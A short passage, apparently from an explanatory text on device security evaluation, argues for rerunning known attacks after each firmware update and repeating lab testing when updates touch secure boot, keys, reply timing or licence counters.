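A repair can also introduce new weaknesses. Johnston and Garcia would ideally repeat the assessment after every change, but a full evaluation of each firmware update would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to rerun every known attack after each update, and to repeat the laboratory work when an update affects secure boot, the device key, the timing of replies or a licence counter. The maker should not decide alone which updates need laboratory work, since it would have to pay for the delay.
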